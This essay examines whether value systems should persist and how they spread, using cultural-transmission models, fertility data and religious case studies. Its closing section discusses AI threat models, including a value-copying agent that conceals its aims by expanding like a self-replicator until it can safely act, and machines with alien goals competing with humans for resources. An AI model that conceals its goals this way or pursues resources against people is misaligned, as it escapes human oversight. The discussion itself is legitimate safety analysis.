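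In *Evolutionary Success* (2023), the biologist Daniel McShea asks what people could mean by calling a species successful. He argues that any judgement of success needs a standard of value, and lists six possible sources: God, reason, nature, culture, the individual and human nature. He thinks nature has no values, since things simply happen or don't. We can say that evolution "values" whatever it tends to promote, but this is a metaphor, and we don't have to share these "values".

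Evolution also promotes many different things. According to McShea, diversity and complexity tend to increase even without natural selection, because organisms accumulate accidental differences. If greater complexity makes a species more likely to die out, a species that succeeds when measured by complexity may fail when measured by survival. Trends in complexity also depend on which organisms and traits we measure. The maximum number of cell types in an animal has risen over the history of animals, but the number of skull bones in vertebrates has tended to fall.

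A species could also succeed by evolution's standard while being miserable, or while destroying its competitors and exhausting its surroundings. McShea warns against starting with one standard and slipping into another, for example by calling humans successful because their population has grown and then citing their happiness as evidence. Principia Cybernetica comes close to doing this, since it takes fitness as its standard but suggests agreeing on social values by finding out which features of societies go with happiness. If freedom and equality do well on this test, we have evidence that they make people happy. We would still need to find out whether they help a society survive, and McShea sees no reason to think that evolution favours our happiness.

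He also says that there is no objective way to choose between the six standards, so if someone simply decides to value whatever evolution promotes, he can't prove them wrong. But evolution promotes many things, and this person would still have to decide which of them to value.

### Cruel values and values without results

The argument for the priority claim doesn't depend on what the values are, so it supports cruel value systems as much as kind ones. Nebel (2022) observes in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* that things can go well or badly for the Nazi Party, but that this gives us no reason to want things to go well for it.

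A defender could say that the persistence of a value system always counts for something, but that the harm a cruel system does outweighs it. We can test this by imagining a cruel system that does no harm. Suppose the last believer in a creed that glorifies torture is dying alone on an island. If he leaves a book behind, a castaway will find it and adopt the creed, but the castaway will never meet anyone either. If persistence always counted for something, we would have some reason to hope that the castaway finds the book, but it is hard to see what that reason could be.

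A defender of this view could more plausibly say that only *good* values should persist. But then they are worth preserving because they are good, and the defender still hasn't explained what makes a value good. We also can't rely on time to remove bad values. *De-Moralization and the Evolution of Invalid Moral Norms* argues that people's consciences can go on restricting them, at great psychological cost, after outside pressure has eased. It counts freedom from unnecessary moral constraints as an important type of moral progress.

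Another objection is that the priority claim confuses holding a value with realising it. Suppose a charity wants to end hunger. If it spends all its money on recruiting, its members will deplore hunger for centuries while people go on starving. If it spends everything on food, it will feed a whole region and then close, and people will gradually stop thinking about hunger. The first plan does more to make the value persist, but the members should surely choose the second.

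The best reply is that valuing things may matter in itself. The philosopher Seana Valentine Shiffrin discusses this possibility in *Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?*, her comments on Scheffler's lectures. According to a reader's summary from 2014, she thinks his doomsday scenario dismays us more because a general human practice would be lost than because valuable projects would be destroyed. If that practice is valuing itself, she may be right that we would mourn it. But valuing would continue even if everyone gave up books for gardening, so this gives us a reason to want there to be people who value things, though not to preserve any particular value.

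### Replacing one person with another

If people matter only because they hold certain values, it shouldn't matter which people hold them. Suppose a hermit is the last person to follow an old religious rule. If he dies tonight, two travellers will find his cell and take up the rule, but if he lives, they will pass by and nobody will follow it after him. The priority claim implies that it would be better if he died, and it seems to give the travellers a reason to kill him.

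Classical utilitarianism has a similar problem. As Nebel notes, it can require us to end a worthwhile life to create a new one. This treats people as containers for happiness, much as the priority claim treats them as containers for values. Cohen objected to treating people as mere "vessels of value". His objection was about how valuable something is, but it also applies to what people care about. Nebel compares the mistake to a view in Plato's *Symposium* that we should love beauty itself rather than beautiful people, because beauty is the same in one person as in another.

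Nebel's explanation is that people are worth caring about for their own sakes, so we have reason to want things to go well for them. The hermit's life as a whole will usually be better if it continues. The travellers' new faith does nothing for him, so it can't make up for what he loses. Creating a new person wouldn't make up for it either. Many philosophers think it can't be better for someone to come into existence than never to exist. If they are right, we have no reason to create people for their own sakes.

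A defender of the priority claim could reply that a value system won't last long if it lets people kill those who hold it. That may be true, but it doesn't protect a hermit whose death nobody will ever discover. The defender could add that many value systems treat every person as irreplaceable. Such a system can last only if its holders would refuse to kill the hermit, even in secret.

This is the best reply, but it leaves her with a dilemma. If the system is right that every person is irreplaceable, the priority claim is wrong. If the system is mistaken, she has to explain why it matters so much that people keep making this mistake. She could call the priority claim self-effacing, like the theories Parfit discusses, but those theories have some other aim, such as making people's lives go well, whereas the priority claim's only aim is for values to last.

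### When two value systems conflict

Suppose two religions share a valley that has only one school. Each teaches that the children must learn its creed and no other, and whichever loses control of the school will die out within a generation. If all that matters is that values persist, we have a reason to save each religion but no way to choose between them.

The defender might give the school to the religion with more followers. But if the religion matters and its followers don't, it isn't clear why two thousand followers would be better than twenty, as long as twenty can keep the religion going.

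She might instead favour whichever creed would last longer. This fits Pepper's picture, in which better adapted cultural patterns displace others. But the villagers can't easily use this rule, because which creed lasts longer depends partly on who gets the school. And if one side seized the school by force and ruled the valley for ever, the rule would favour that side.

Her best reply is that we should try to keep both, perhaps by building a second school. That is good advice, but it isn't always possible. When it isn't, other moral views also find these conflicts hard, so having no ready answer isn't a decisive objection. But people who hold those views can at least ask whether the children would suffer under one creed, or whether one of the creeds is true. Someone who thinks only the persistence of values matters can't treat these questions as important in themselves.

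### Good things that depend on people caring

We can also want values to persist for more modest reasons. A hospital can do good for centuries, but only if people go on caring about the sick or have some other reason to run it well. Hanson similarly points out that to promote something long after our deaths, we usually need to promote things now that will last. In these cases, a value should persist because of the good it does. If nurses motivated by professional pride looked after patients as well as nurses motivated by compassion, the patients' health would give us no reason to prefer compassion.

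Some philosophers think the survival of humanity matters for reasons beyond the good it does individuals. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that billions of people will die even if humanity doesn't go extinct. The main difference between that and extinction seems to be that others will survive them. This may matter because the future could contain a huge number of flourishing lives. Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, explores a different answer, that we should sustain humanity because it has final value.

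This resembles the priority claim, since humanity can outlast any of its members. *'Humanity'* suggests that people seem to think of humanity as a kind of corporate entity independent of its parts. But humanity isn't a value system, and it could survive even if every human value changed.

The final value of humanity's survival is also controversial. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* argues against counting such values in addition to the welfare of future people. In *A good exit*, Handfield thinks the main reasons to prolong our species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending it sooner.

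### Loyalty and conservation

Attachments can also give people reason to preserve a tradition. A woman whose grandmother rang the village bells may have a reason to keep ringing them that a visitor doesn't have. On Scheffler's view, as Nebel presents it, if we value something that is worth valuing, we have reason to preserve it even when we could replace it with something as good or better. This allows for loyalty to traditions without supporting cruel ones. In one of Oxford's *2015 Uehiro Lectures*, Scheffler argued that this disposition to preserve what we value strongly supports concern for future generations, and considered whether the disposition involves an irrational bias about time.

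Loyalty doesn't make the persistence of values central to morality, because the bell-ringer's reason depends on her own attachment. Nebel doubts that attachment fully explains even our reasons for preserving things. He doesn't value opera or Slavic literature, but thinks he has some reason to prevent their destruction.

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a broader bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. We can value something as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to us, and not just for how much value it has. For example, he thinks if we happily destroy a fine statue to make a slightly better one, we treat the first as a mere container for beauty. He also suggests, more briefly, that we should accept some things as given. McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, develops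 the related view that we should appreciate the world we have been given.

Nebel finds several problems with Cohen's principle. We don't have reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when we could have a better one. The principle also doesn't account for valuable things we have already lost. Suppose All Souls, an Oxford college that Cohen wanted to preserve, became a Christian rock label. If the label had any value of its own, we would have some reason to preserve it, but Cohen's principle would give us no reason to bring back the college.

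*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that consequentialists can explain many of Cohen's examples by saying that an object's history adds to its final value, so a replacement would usually be worth less. But the paper allows that we may have stronger reason to preserve some things than to create others.

If Cohen is right, we may have reason to preserve some value systems, such as a monastery's old rule of hospitality. But people are also valuable things that already exist, and he thinks it is wrong to treat them as replaceable. So his view gives us a reason to reject the priority claim.

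Other people think that something can be bad only if it harms an individual who can feel or want things. Suppose the last five monks who follow the rule die contentedly in old age, and nobody ever misses the rule. On this view, nothing bad has happened to it, because a rule can't suffer. Cohen could still regret its loss. Nebel leans towards the view that friendships, ecosystems and artworks can also be worth caring about for their own sakes, so he might see some loss too.

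They needn't disagree about what the monks may do to prevent it. If the monks could save their rule only by locking up a boy and raising him to follow it, Cohen could say that the boy's freedom matters more, since his principle is only a bias towards keeping what is valuable. Under the priority claim, the boy would matter only as someone who could carry on the rule.

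## How value systems spread and die out

A monastic rule disappears when its last follower dies without having taught it to anyone. Other value systems survive because their followers have many children, win converts or rarely leave. According to the selection claim, value systems whose followers want them to last displace those whose followers don't. Whether this is true depends on how much that wish contributes to a value system's spread, compared with other causes.

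### How selection works on values

Selection can act on values only if people hold different ones and get them at least partly from others. For example, a child who grows up among the devout is more likely than average to become devout. Some values must also gain more holders than others from one generation to the next. This can happen because people seldom give them up, because their holders have more children, or because outsiders adopt them. As long as these differences continue, the values that gain holders fastest become more common.

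Children learn values from their parents, but also from friends, teachers and institutions such as churches and armies. Fog (1999), in *Cultural selection*, describes how the nineteenth-century economist Walter Bagehot thought practices could spread between families as well as within them. When one people conquers another, Bagehot argued, the losers may adopt the winners' art of war, so stronger ways of fighting spread. He didn't think this was necessarily an improvement, since it favours strength in war but may not favour any other skill.

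Values can spread and last without anyone wanting them to. Fog compares pop songs to parasites that compete for people's minds, but adds that a song has no will to become popular. People sing a catchy tune more often, and others pick it up. Followers of a creed that forbids contraception will tend to have large families, and a creed that requires a weekly meal together may keep its members because they enjoy the company. The people who made these rules needn't have been thinking about whether the creed would last.

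What people want can still affect how fast things change. Fog gives the example of factories competing to make the cheapest goods. Those that use cheap energy and labour may take over because the others go bankrupt, or because clever managers look for cheap resources before their factories run out of money. Production gets cheaper either way, but sooner when managers look for savings. Similarly, most surviving religions might run schools because religions without schools died out, or because their leaders saw that schools would keep the young from leaving.

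### A loyal religion and a growing one

Suppose a strict religion keeps 99 per cent of its members in each generation, and its members have just enough children to replace themselves. An easygoing religion keeps 90 per cent, but its members have enough children to multiply its numbers by 1.2 before anyone leaves. In each generation, the strict religion shrinks by 1 per cent and the easygoing religion grows by 8 per cent (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08).

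If both start with 1,000 members, the strict religion will have about 760 after 27 generations and the easygoing one about 8,000. The ratio of easygoing to strict members grows by a factor of 1.08/0.99, or about 1.09, in each generation, and by a factor of slightly more than ten over 27 generations.

The outcome depended on how many children each group had and how many of those children stayed, even if the strict believers worried constantly about keeping their faith alive and the easygoing ones never thought about it. The easygoing religion could have lost even more of its members and still gained on the strict one, as long as it kept more than 82.5 per cent of them (0.99/1.2).

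Even a religion that keeps every member has a retention factor of only 1, so its growth has to come from births or converts. Loyalty does help a religion that is already growing. If the easygoing believers began to care about their religion's future and taught their children well enough to keep 95 per cent of them, its growth factor would rise from 1.08 to 1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14. But if the teaching left them time for fewer children, and their numbers multiplied by only 1.1 before anyone left, the factor would be 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045, below the original 1.08.

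The example also shows that the selection claim is ambiguous. A value system might count as seeking its own persistence whenever it leads people to do things that increase the number of people who hold it. The easygoing religion then seeks persistence too, and the claim is close to true by definition. Alternatively, a system might count as seeking persistence only if its holders want it to last. The claim is then more interesting, but it could be false, because in the example the religion whose members lack this wish wins.

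### When parents want their children to be like them

The wish matters much more in a model economists developed to explain why minorities keep their religions and languages. The model builds on earlier work by Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, which Bisin and Verdier (2008) summarise in *Cultural Transmission*.

A share q of the population has trait a, and everyone else has trait b. Each parent has one child. A parent with trait a succeeds in teaching it to the child with probability d_a. If the teaching fails, the child copies an adult picked at random, who has trait a with probability q. The child of a parent with trait a therefore ends up with the same trait with probability d_a + (1 − d_a)q. The child of a parent with trait b gets trait a only if the parent's teaching fails and the child then copies someone with trait a, which has probability (1 − d_b)q. Counting both kinds of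 family, the share with trait a in the next generation is

q[d_a + (1 − d_a)q] + (1 − q)(1 − d_b)q = q + q(1 − q)(d_a − d_b).

The share of trait a thus changes by q(1 − q)(d_a − d_b) in each generation. If d_a and d_b are fixed, the trait that parents teach more successfully eventually replaces the other. For example, if parents with trait a succeed 50 per cent of the time and parents with trait b succeed 40 per cent, trait a grows from a tenth of the population to nine-tenths in roughly 44 generations.

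Bisin and Verdier point out that this is hard to reconcile with history. Until the 1960s, many social scientists expected immigrants to the United States to blend quickly into a "melting pot", but they didn't. Basques, Catalans and French-speaking Quebecers also stayed attached to their languages and customs inside larger states.

Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, explain this by letting parents decide how hard to try to pass on their own cultural trait. They assume that parents care about their children but judge the children's lives by the parents' own preferences, an assumption they call imperfect empathy. Religious parents, for instance, may want their daughter to have a successful career but be sorry if she has to adopt secular attitudes to get it. Parents therefore prefer to have a child who shares their trait. Let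 V be how much more a parent values having such a child than having one with the other trait.

Teaching takes time and money. In a later survey, *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*, Bisin and Verdier (2011) simplify the model by assuming that a probability d of success costs ½d². A parent with trait a then chooses d_a to maximise

V_a[d_a + (1 − d_a)q] − ½d_a².

A small increase in d_a raises the first term at the rate V_a(1 − q) and the term subtracted from it at the rate d_a, so parents with trait a do best by choosing d_a = (1 − q)V_a. Parents with trait b similarly choose d_b = qV_b. Parents therefore put more effort into teaching their trait when fewer people share it. If nearly everyone nearby is Catholic, for example, Catholic parents can teach their faith less because their children are likely to pick it up from neighbours.

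The shares stop changing when parents of both kinds teach equally hard. Setting (1 − q)V_a equal to qV_b gives

q* = V_a/(V_a + V_b).

Suppose V_a is 0.6 and V_b is 0.3. Then q* is 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds. The population approaches this mixture from either side:

| Share with trait a | Effort by parents with a | Effort by parents with b | Change in the share of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.03 | +0.046 |
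| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | +0.038 |
| 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.27 | −0.019 |

Parents with trait a want children like themselves twice as much as parents with trait b do, yet a third of the population continues to have trait b. A stronger wish to pass on a trait increases its share of the population but doesn't eliminate the other trait.

However, if parents with trait b don't mind which trait their children have, V_b is 0 and they don't teach at all. The share of trait a then grows in every generation, and trait b disappears. This is the model's best support for the selection claim. But trait b may disappear very slowly. With V_a at 0.6, it falls from 50% of the population to 10% in about 17 generations, then takes about another 150 to fall to 1%. The decline slows because parents with trait a have less reason to teach when their children will hardly ever meet anyone with trait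 b.

### A shared child or a shared value?

The parents in this model want their own children to share their trait, but they don't consider their grandchildren or how common the trait is elsewhere, so their wish isn't quite a wish for a value to persist. A mother might hope her son will be honest because she thinks it is the best way for him to live, without having any view about the future of honesty.

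At the stable mixture in the example, parents of both kinds have the same success rate in teaching, 0.2, so their efforts cancel out. If everyone stopped teaching, two-thirds of the population would still have trait a. Bisin and Verdier conclude that parents put too much effort into teaching, since both groups could do less without changing how common either trait becomes.

At the stable mixture, the teaching does nothing for the persistence of either trait, but each parent still has a good reason to do it, because parents in the model care about whether their own children share their trait, not just how common it is. A child of a parent with trait a has a 73 per cent chance of sharing it, compared with 67 per cent without the teaching. With V_a at 0.6, that difference is worth 0.04 to the parent, which is more than the teaching's cost of 0.02. Parents with trait b gain just as much.

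### What the model leaves out

In the model, a trait disappears when its holders don't wish to pass it on, because they have no other way to influence their own children in particular. But real parents pass on a great deal without trying. A family that sings in the evenings may raise children who love singing, even if nobody has thought about whether they should.

Suppose parents with trait b make no effort to pass it on, but one child in ten picks it up just from living with them, so that d_b is always 0.1. Parents with trait a still have a wish of 0.6. The shares now stop changing when (1 − q) × 0.6 = 0.1, so trait b lasts indefinitely in a sixth of the population, even though its holders have no wish to pass it on.

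The model also assumes that teaching works equally well however rare a trait is. Bisin and Verdier consider an alternative they call "It takes a village to raise a child," in which a child takes on the parent's trait directly only if the parent's effort succeeds and the first role model the child meets has the same trait. Parents with a very rare trait then have little chance of success, so they make little effort. With the same cost of effort, the direct transmission rates are d_a = q²(1 − q)V_a and d_b = (1 − q)²qV_b. Trait a grows when its share q is above V_b/(V_a + V_b) and shrinks below it.

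If holders of trait a wish to pass it on with a strength of 0.6, and their rivals wish to pass on their own trait with a strength of 0.3, this threshold is one-third. Trait a then takes over if it starts at 40 per cent but disappears if it starts at 30 per cent, even though its holders' wish is twice as strong. A small sect could therefore die out however badly its members wanted their children to follow them, unless they could gather somewhere and make up a larger share of the people around their children.

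Parents in the model also have only one child each. If instead all parents have the same fixed chance of passing on their trait directly, and those with one trait have more children, that trait takes over. But larger families help a trait spread only to the extent that children adopt their parents' trait. If every child copied a random adult, a trait would gain nothing even if its holders had ten children each.

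When parents can choose how many children to have but not how hard to teach them, parents with the majority trait have more children, because they can expect their children to share it. The majority then grows, at least when parents in both groups care enough about whether their children share their trait. If parents can choose both family size and teaching effort, a stable mixture of traits becomes possible again.

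Finally, a parent's wish may depend on what the trait does for the child. Parents who love their language may still encourage their children to speak the majority's language to help them find work. Bulte and Horan (2011), in *Intergenerational transmission of preferences*, study parents with perfect empathy, who judge their children's lives as the children would. In their model, one trait takes over, and which one depends on history and on what people expect.

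### Does selection favour the wish itself?

If parents differ in whether they want children like themselves, selection might act on that wish too. *Agents with imperfect empathy may survive natural selection* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) compares families who always pass on their own trait with families who teach their children whichever trait best suits present conditions. Children inherit their parents' way of choosing which trait to teach.

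There are two possible conditions, and each trait suits one of them. A person has fitness H if their trait suits the conditions and a lower fitness L if it doesn't. Learning a trait different from one's parent's reduces fitness by c. For example, if H is 10, L is 7 and c is 2.5, a person whose parent's trait doesn't suit the conditions always gains in the short run by learning one that does, because 10 − 2.5 is more than 7.

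If conditions change every generation, adapting reduces a family's fitness to 7.5 each time. Families who never adapt, and simply pass on their own trait, alternate between 7 and 10. Fitness multiplies across generations, so their long-run average is the geometric mean, √(7 × 10), or about 8.4, and they do better than the families who adapt. If conditions hardly ever change, the families who adapt have a fitness of 10 nearly all the time, and they do better.

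Bisin and Verdier show that families who always pass on their own trait take over if the probability that conditions change in a given generation is greater than

ln(H/L) / [ln(H/L) + ln(HL/(H − c)²)],

provided that HL is greater than (H − c)² and c is no greater than H − L. With the numbers in the example, the probability must be above 0.62. It must always be above one-half, so conditions have to change more often than they stay the same. That seems a lot to ask, given that a generation lasts twenty-five years or more and many conditions, such as a region's climate, usually change more slowly.

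The model therefore gives a possible reason people might have evolved to want children who share their values, but only in a very unstable world. It compares only two simple strategies, and parents who usually pass on their own values but change them after a clear and lasting shift in conditions might do better than parents who follow either one.

### Large families and changing minds

Selection through family size happens in real populations. Vogl and Freese (2020), in *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values*, used General Social Survey responses from 12,017 American adults over 25, collected between 2004 and 2018. People with more siblings were more likely to oppose abortion and same-sex marriage, as were people with more children. Each additional sibling was associated with a rise of 2.6 percentage points in opposition to abortion and 2.3 points in opposition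 to same-sex marriage.

Suppose ten couples oppose same-sex marriage and have four children each, ten support it and have two each, and all the children agree with their parents. Half the parents are opposed, but two-thirds of the children are (40 of 60). Vogl and Freese estimated the size of this effect by weighting each person by 1 divided by the number of children in the family they grew up in. In the example, the opposed children count as 40 × ¼ = 10 and the others as 20 × ½ = 10, which brings opposition back to half.

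The actual effect was much smaller than in this example, since children often disagree with their parents and family sizes differ less sharply. Over the whole period, 57 per cent of people opposed abortion, compared with 53 per cent after the reweighting. For same-sex marriage, the figures were 41 and 38 per cent. Vogl and Freese estimate that 54.8 million adults opposed same-sex marriage in 2018, and that there would have been 7.9 million fewer if family size had been unrelated to people's views.

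Vogl and Freese describe this as natural selection on culture and note that it doesn't require any genetic difference. But it is weak evidence about the effect of wanting a value to last. Larger families helped spread traditional views about the family, and Vogl and Freese found no similar pattern for conservative views on taxes, immigration or guns. Someone can want low taxes to endure as much as someone else wants traditional marriage to. The difference seems to be that people who hold traditional views of the family tend to have more children.

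A view may become more common largely because of other traits that go with it. People who are more religious or less educated tend to come from larger families and to hold more conservative views on the family. When Vogl and Freese adjusted for religion and education, the link between having more siblings and opposing abortion shrank by 82 to 87 per cent, and the link with opposing same-sex marriage shrank by 70 to 75 per cent.

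Changes of opinion also had a much larger effect than births. Between 2004 and 2018, opposition to same-sex marriage fell from 58 to 25 per cent, although larger families were pushing it up throughout. It fell evenly among people from small and large families. A value system can therefore have an advantage in births and still lose most of its support within a generation.

There is similar evidence from Europe. *Demography leads to more conservative European societies*, by Fieder and Huber, used one survey of 66,188 people in 15 countries and another of 121,248 people in 12 countries. In most of the countries in the first survey, people with more conservative attitudes had more children and grandchildren than liberals, according to PsyPost's *Demographic differences in fertility linked to generational shifts in the political landscape*. Again, this doesn't show whether people wanted their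 politics to outlive them.

### The Amish and the Shakers

The Shakers, an American religious group that flourished in the nineteenth century, show how much a value system's survival depends on births. They required celibacy, so they could gain members only by converting adults or by taking in children and hoping they would stay. They sent out missionaries and built whole villages around their way of life, so they must have cared whether it lasted. But to keep their numbers steady, each Shaker had to bring in an average of one lasting member over a lifetime. They once had thousands of members, and only a handful remain.

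The Amish have large families and have grown rapidly, although few outsiders join them. They run many of their own schools, speak a German dialect at home and limit their contact with the surrounding society. Most of their children choose to be baptised into the church as adults.

The Amish work hard to pass on their way of life, and it is spreading, but keeping their young in the community produces growth only because they have so many children. This makes them a weaker example for the selection claim than they seem. Suppose couples in a similar community have six children each. The community would triple in a generation if every child stayed, would still grow if half left, and would shrink only if fewer than a third stayed. If couples had two children each, it would shrink unless every child stayed or some outsiders joined.

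Their separateness also resembles a version of the model that Bisin and Verdier call "Do not talk to strangers," in which parents choose their children's neighbours, friends and teachers as well as how hard to teach at home. Choosing the children's company makes teaching more effective, and this version, like the basic model, leads to a stable mixture of traits.

### What people do to pass on a religion

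Some direct evidence suggests that parents want their children to share their religion and make sacrifices to bring this about. Bisin and Verdier report research with Giorgio Topa that used the General Social Survey from 1972 to 1996. Rates of intermarriage and of children following their parents' religion were consistent with Protestants, Catholics and Jews all strongly wanting children of their own faith. People can act on this wish by marrying within their faith, since two parents who agree can teach the same thing.

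The evidence is less clear on whether parents try harder when their group is small. Danny Cohen-Zada found that in the United States, demand for private religious schooling falls as a religious minority's share of the population rises. This fits the basic model, in which parents in a larger group leave more of the teaching to society. But Eleonora Patacchini and Yves Zenou found the opposite in British education, where parents' efforts and the social environment reinforced each other. If that effect is strong enough, small groups will tend to disappear, as in the "it takes a village" version of the model.

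Counting how many people change religion doesn't tell us which religions are growing, because people may be moving in both directions. In the model's stable mixture, two-thirds of people have trait a. 27 per cent of their children end up with trait b, while 53 per cent of the children of people with trait b end up with trait a. Since there are twice as many families with trait a, the same number of children switch in each direction. About 36 per cent of people differ from their parents in every generation, yet the share of people with each trait stays the same. To learn whether a religion is growing, we need to know how many people it gains and loses, and how many children its members have.

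### Are values enough like genes?

All these calculations assume that a person either has a value or lacks it, but people can accept only part of a value system. Bisin and Verdier mention someone who shares most of the Catholic Church's values but is uneasy about its requirement that priests be celibate. People also combine values from different sources. Bisin, Carvalho and Verdier (2023), in *Cultural Transmission and Religion*, extend the approach to the blending of religious beliefs, and Bisin and Verdier (2026), in *Economic Models of Identity Formation and Cultural Transmission*, survey models in which people build their identities from combinations of characteristics.

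Blending makes it harder to say which value system has won. If two religions merge, and everyone keeps the festivals of one and the moral code of the other, we could say that both survived or that neither did. Blending can also reduce the variation that selection needs. Suppose people rate the importance of tradition from 0 to 10, couples form at random, and each child's rating is the average of the parents' ratings. The variance of the ratings then halves each generation, and after seven generations less than one per cent remains. In practice, children don't match the average exactly, and people tend to marry others who share their views, so differences can last much longer.

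Part of the approach survives this objection. Vogl and Freese could show that people from larger families are more conservative about the family without treating values as indivisible units. They only needed children to resemble their parents to some degree. But the more people mix and adjust their values, the less sense it makes to describe what happens as one value system displacing another.

A related objection is that children work out values for themselves from what adults say and do, rather than copying them as cells copy genes. Their interpretations may tend to shift in the same direction. Suppose families who keep a strict fast have 5 per cent more children than they need to replace themselves, but one in ten of their children concludes that going without meat is enough. The number of strict families is then multiplied by 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 in each generation, so strict fasting declines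 even though these families have more than enough children to replace themselves.

We could count these children as people the strict religion has failed to keep, and the arithmetic would be the same. But both they and their parents may think they have kept the faith, since they still call what they do a fast and observe it on the same days. Parents who want their values to last might pass on the name and the calendar while the value itself slowly changes. And if children everywhere find light fasts more reasonable than strict ones, light fasting will become common even in places that have never had contact with each other. We would learn more about why by studying how people think than by comparing how fast different religions grow.

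Religious leaders and institutions can also deliberately influence which beliefs spread, as Bisin, Carvalho and Verdier point out. A bishop who sees young people leaving can change the services, start a youth club or relax a rule. Growth and retention rates then depend partly on the plans of people who can foresee the effects of those rates.

### Fitness depends on the surroundings

Fog argues that fitness is meaningful only relative to a particular environment and way of spreading. His example is smoking, which spread over most of the world because people enjoy it and find it hard to stop, although it damages their health and makes them less likely to have healthy children. Smoking is therefore fit as a habit that people pick up from one another, but unfit in terms of reproduction. A value might similarly gain many converts while reducing the number of children its holders have, as celibacy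 did for the Shakers.

Fog also argues that different circumstances favour different value systems. Among groups that are always fighting, those that demand discipline and self-sacrifice tend to defeat the others and impose their culture on them. When a group has no enemies, for instance on a remote island, a large army wastes resources and people are more likely to rebel against harsh rulers, so values that leave individuals free and content do better. Fog admits that this theory is simplistic, but thinks that a young field needs simple models that give a broad outlook.

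The wish to make a value system last may help it in some places and harm it in others. In a time of war, a group whose religion punished anyone who left might hold together and conquer its neighbours. The same punishments could drive people away once the wars were over and they had somewhere else to go.

Moore's point about the "fittest to survive" applies here too, since calling a value system fit just because it has spread doesn't explain why it spread. To test whether fitter systems spread, we need to measure how many children their members have and how many of those children stay, then see whether each system grows as those figures predict. Even a good prediction may not hold for long. The easygoing religion needed 27 generations to gain tenfold on the strict one, or nearly seven hundred years at twenty-five years per generation. In that time, a war, a new school law or a better contraceptive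 could easily change which religion was growing faster.

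## Competition among agents who plan ahead

Agents who understood selection perfectly might be able to keep any values, as long as they also did what survival required. For example, a bishop who foresees that young people will leave for a livelier church can start a choir before any of them go. The better the leaders of all churches understood what makes a church grow, the more similar their methods would become, and the less likely one church would be to displace another.

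### Growing for the sake of something else

Suppose one agent, the librarian, wants to fill the universe with libraries, and another, the copier, wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the librarian can plan ahead, it will expand just as fast as the copier, even though everything the copier does adds to its numbers. The librarian will gather resources and defend itself first, and build the libraries later, because building them now would let the copier take everything. Selection favours agents that expand, whether they want to expand for its own sake or as a means to something else.

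Animals rarely decide what to do by reasoning back from a distant goal, so the ones that have multiplied so far are those with drives, such as hunger and lust, that led them to multiply without meaning to. People can plan further ahead, but they can't reliably copy their values into their children. A foundation has a similar problem, because it can hire only the people available, and they bring their own values. An artificial agent that could copy its values exactly into its successors would not have this problem.

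Even among such agents, selection would favour patience. Suppose the librarian and the copier start with equal resources, and each produces new resources equal to 10 per cent of its holdings every period. The copier reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent. The librarian spends a twentieth of its output on libraries and grows by 9.5 per cent. After 200 periods the copier holds (1.10/1.095)²⁰⁰, or about 2.5, times as much as the librarian. After 1,000 periods it holds about 95 times as much.

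The librarian can keep up with the copier by postponing its spending, and until it starts to spend, nobody could tell the two apart by their behavior. If it reinvests everything for 200 periods and then spends all it has, it can build about 47 times as many libraries as it would have built by spending a little each period, but it will have nothing left to protect them with. It can safely start building once every resource within reach has an owner and owners can defend what they have. Otherwise, it falls further behind in each period in which it spends, so it might postpone the libraries forever.

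In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considered what might happen to agents that don't postpone. People spend a lot of time on art, conversation and play. If minds were easy to copy, agents that only worked might multiply faster and replace everyone who did anything else. Minds might also hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient standard modules, until there was plenty of intelligent activity but nobody conscious. Bostrom argues that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a worldwide policy that changes which ways of living help agents multiply. That would require what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

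### Copying a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful that agents with good values could keep up without such a policy. He assumes that for any strategy an AI with alien goals could use to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much *flexible* influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. They need this flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

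Suppose such machines control 1 per cent of the world's resources. If people form 99 groups, each as effective as the machines, then none of the hundred parties has an advantage. Each can expect to end up with 1 per cent, so people can expect to keep 99 per cent in total. Christiano takes this argument from Jessica Taylor. He thinks it works best for gathering resources, because a machine that serves people can do what its rival does and put the money it makes into a different bank account.

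Christiano says the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to reason from, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. Historically, the most important has been the drift of values between generations. A sixteenth-century nobleman with very specific wishes for the future had little chance of making people today share them, but one who trusted later generations to be wiser only had to wait. This drift doesn't worry Christiano much, because his own values came from many generations that each gave way to the next, and he is inclined to give way to future people in turn. He also thinks there is a good chance that machines will make most decisions within sixty years, which would make handing over to a new generation optional.

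Some values may also spread more easily than others. It might be easier to persuade people to make the universe as complex as possible than to pursue a subtler aim, and agents with the subtler aim can't copy that advantage. An agent that doesn't care whether the world survives can take risks that others won't, though Christiano doubts this matters much at present.

People also want things other than influence over the distant future. If the machines start with 1 per cent of the resources and invest all of it in such influence, while people invest only a tenth of theirs, the machines make 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9 per cent, of the total investment. Christiano thinks this would give the machines only a one-time advantage. That seems right if people reinvest everything their tenth earns, but if they keep drawing on it, as the librarian did, the gap will go on growing.

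A majority could also take back the advantage, for instance by taxing savers. In the earlier example, a tax of about 0.45 per cent of the copier's holdings each period would slow its growth to the librarian's 9.5 per cent. More generally, Christiano points out that a large majority doesn't have to copy what a minority does, because it can stop the minority from doing it.

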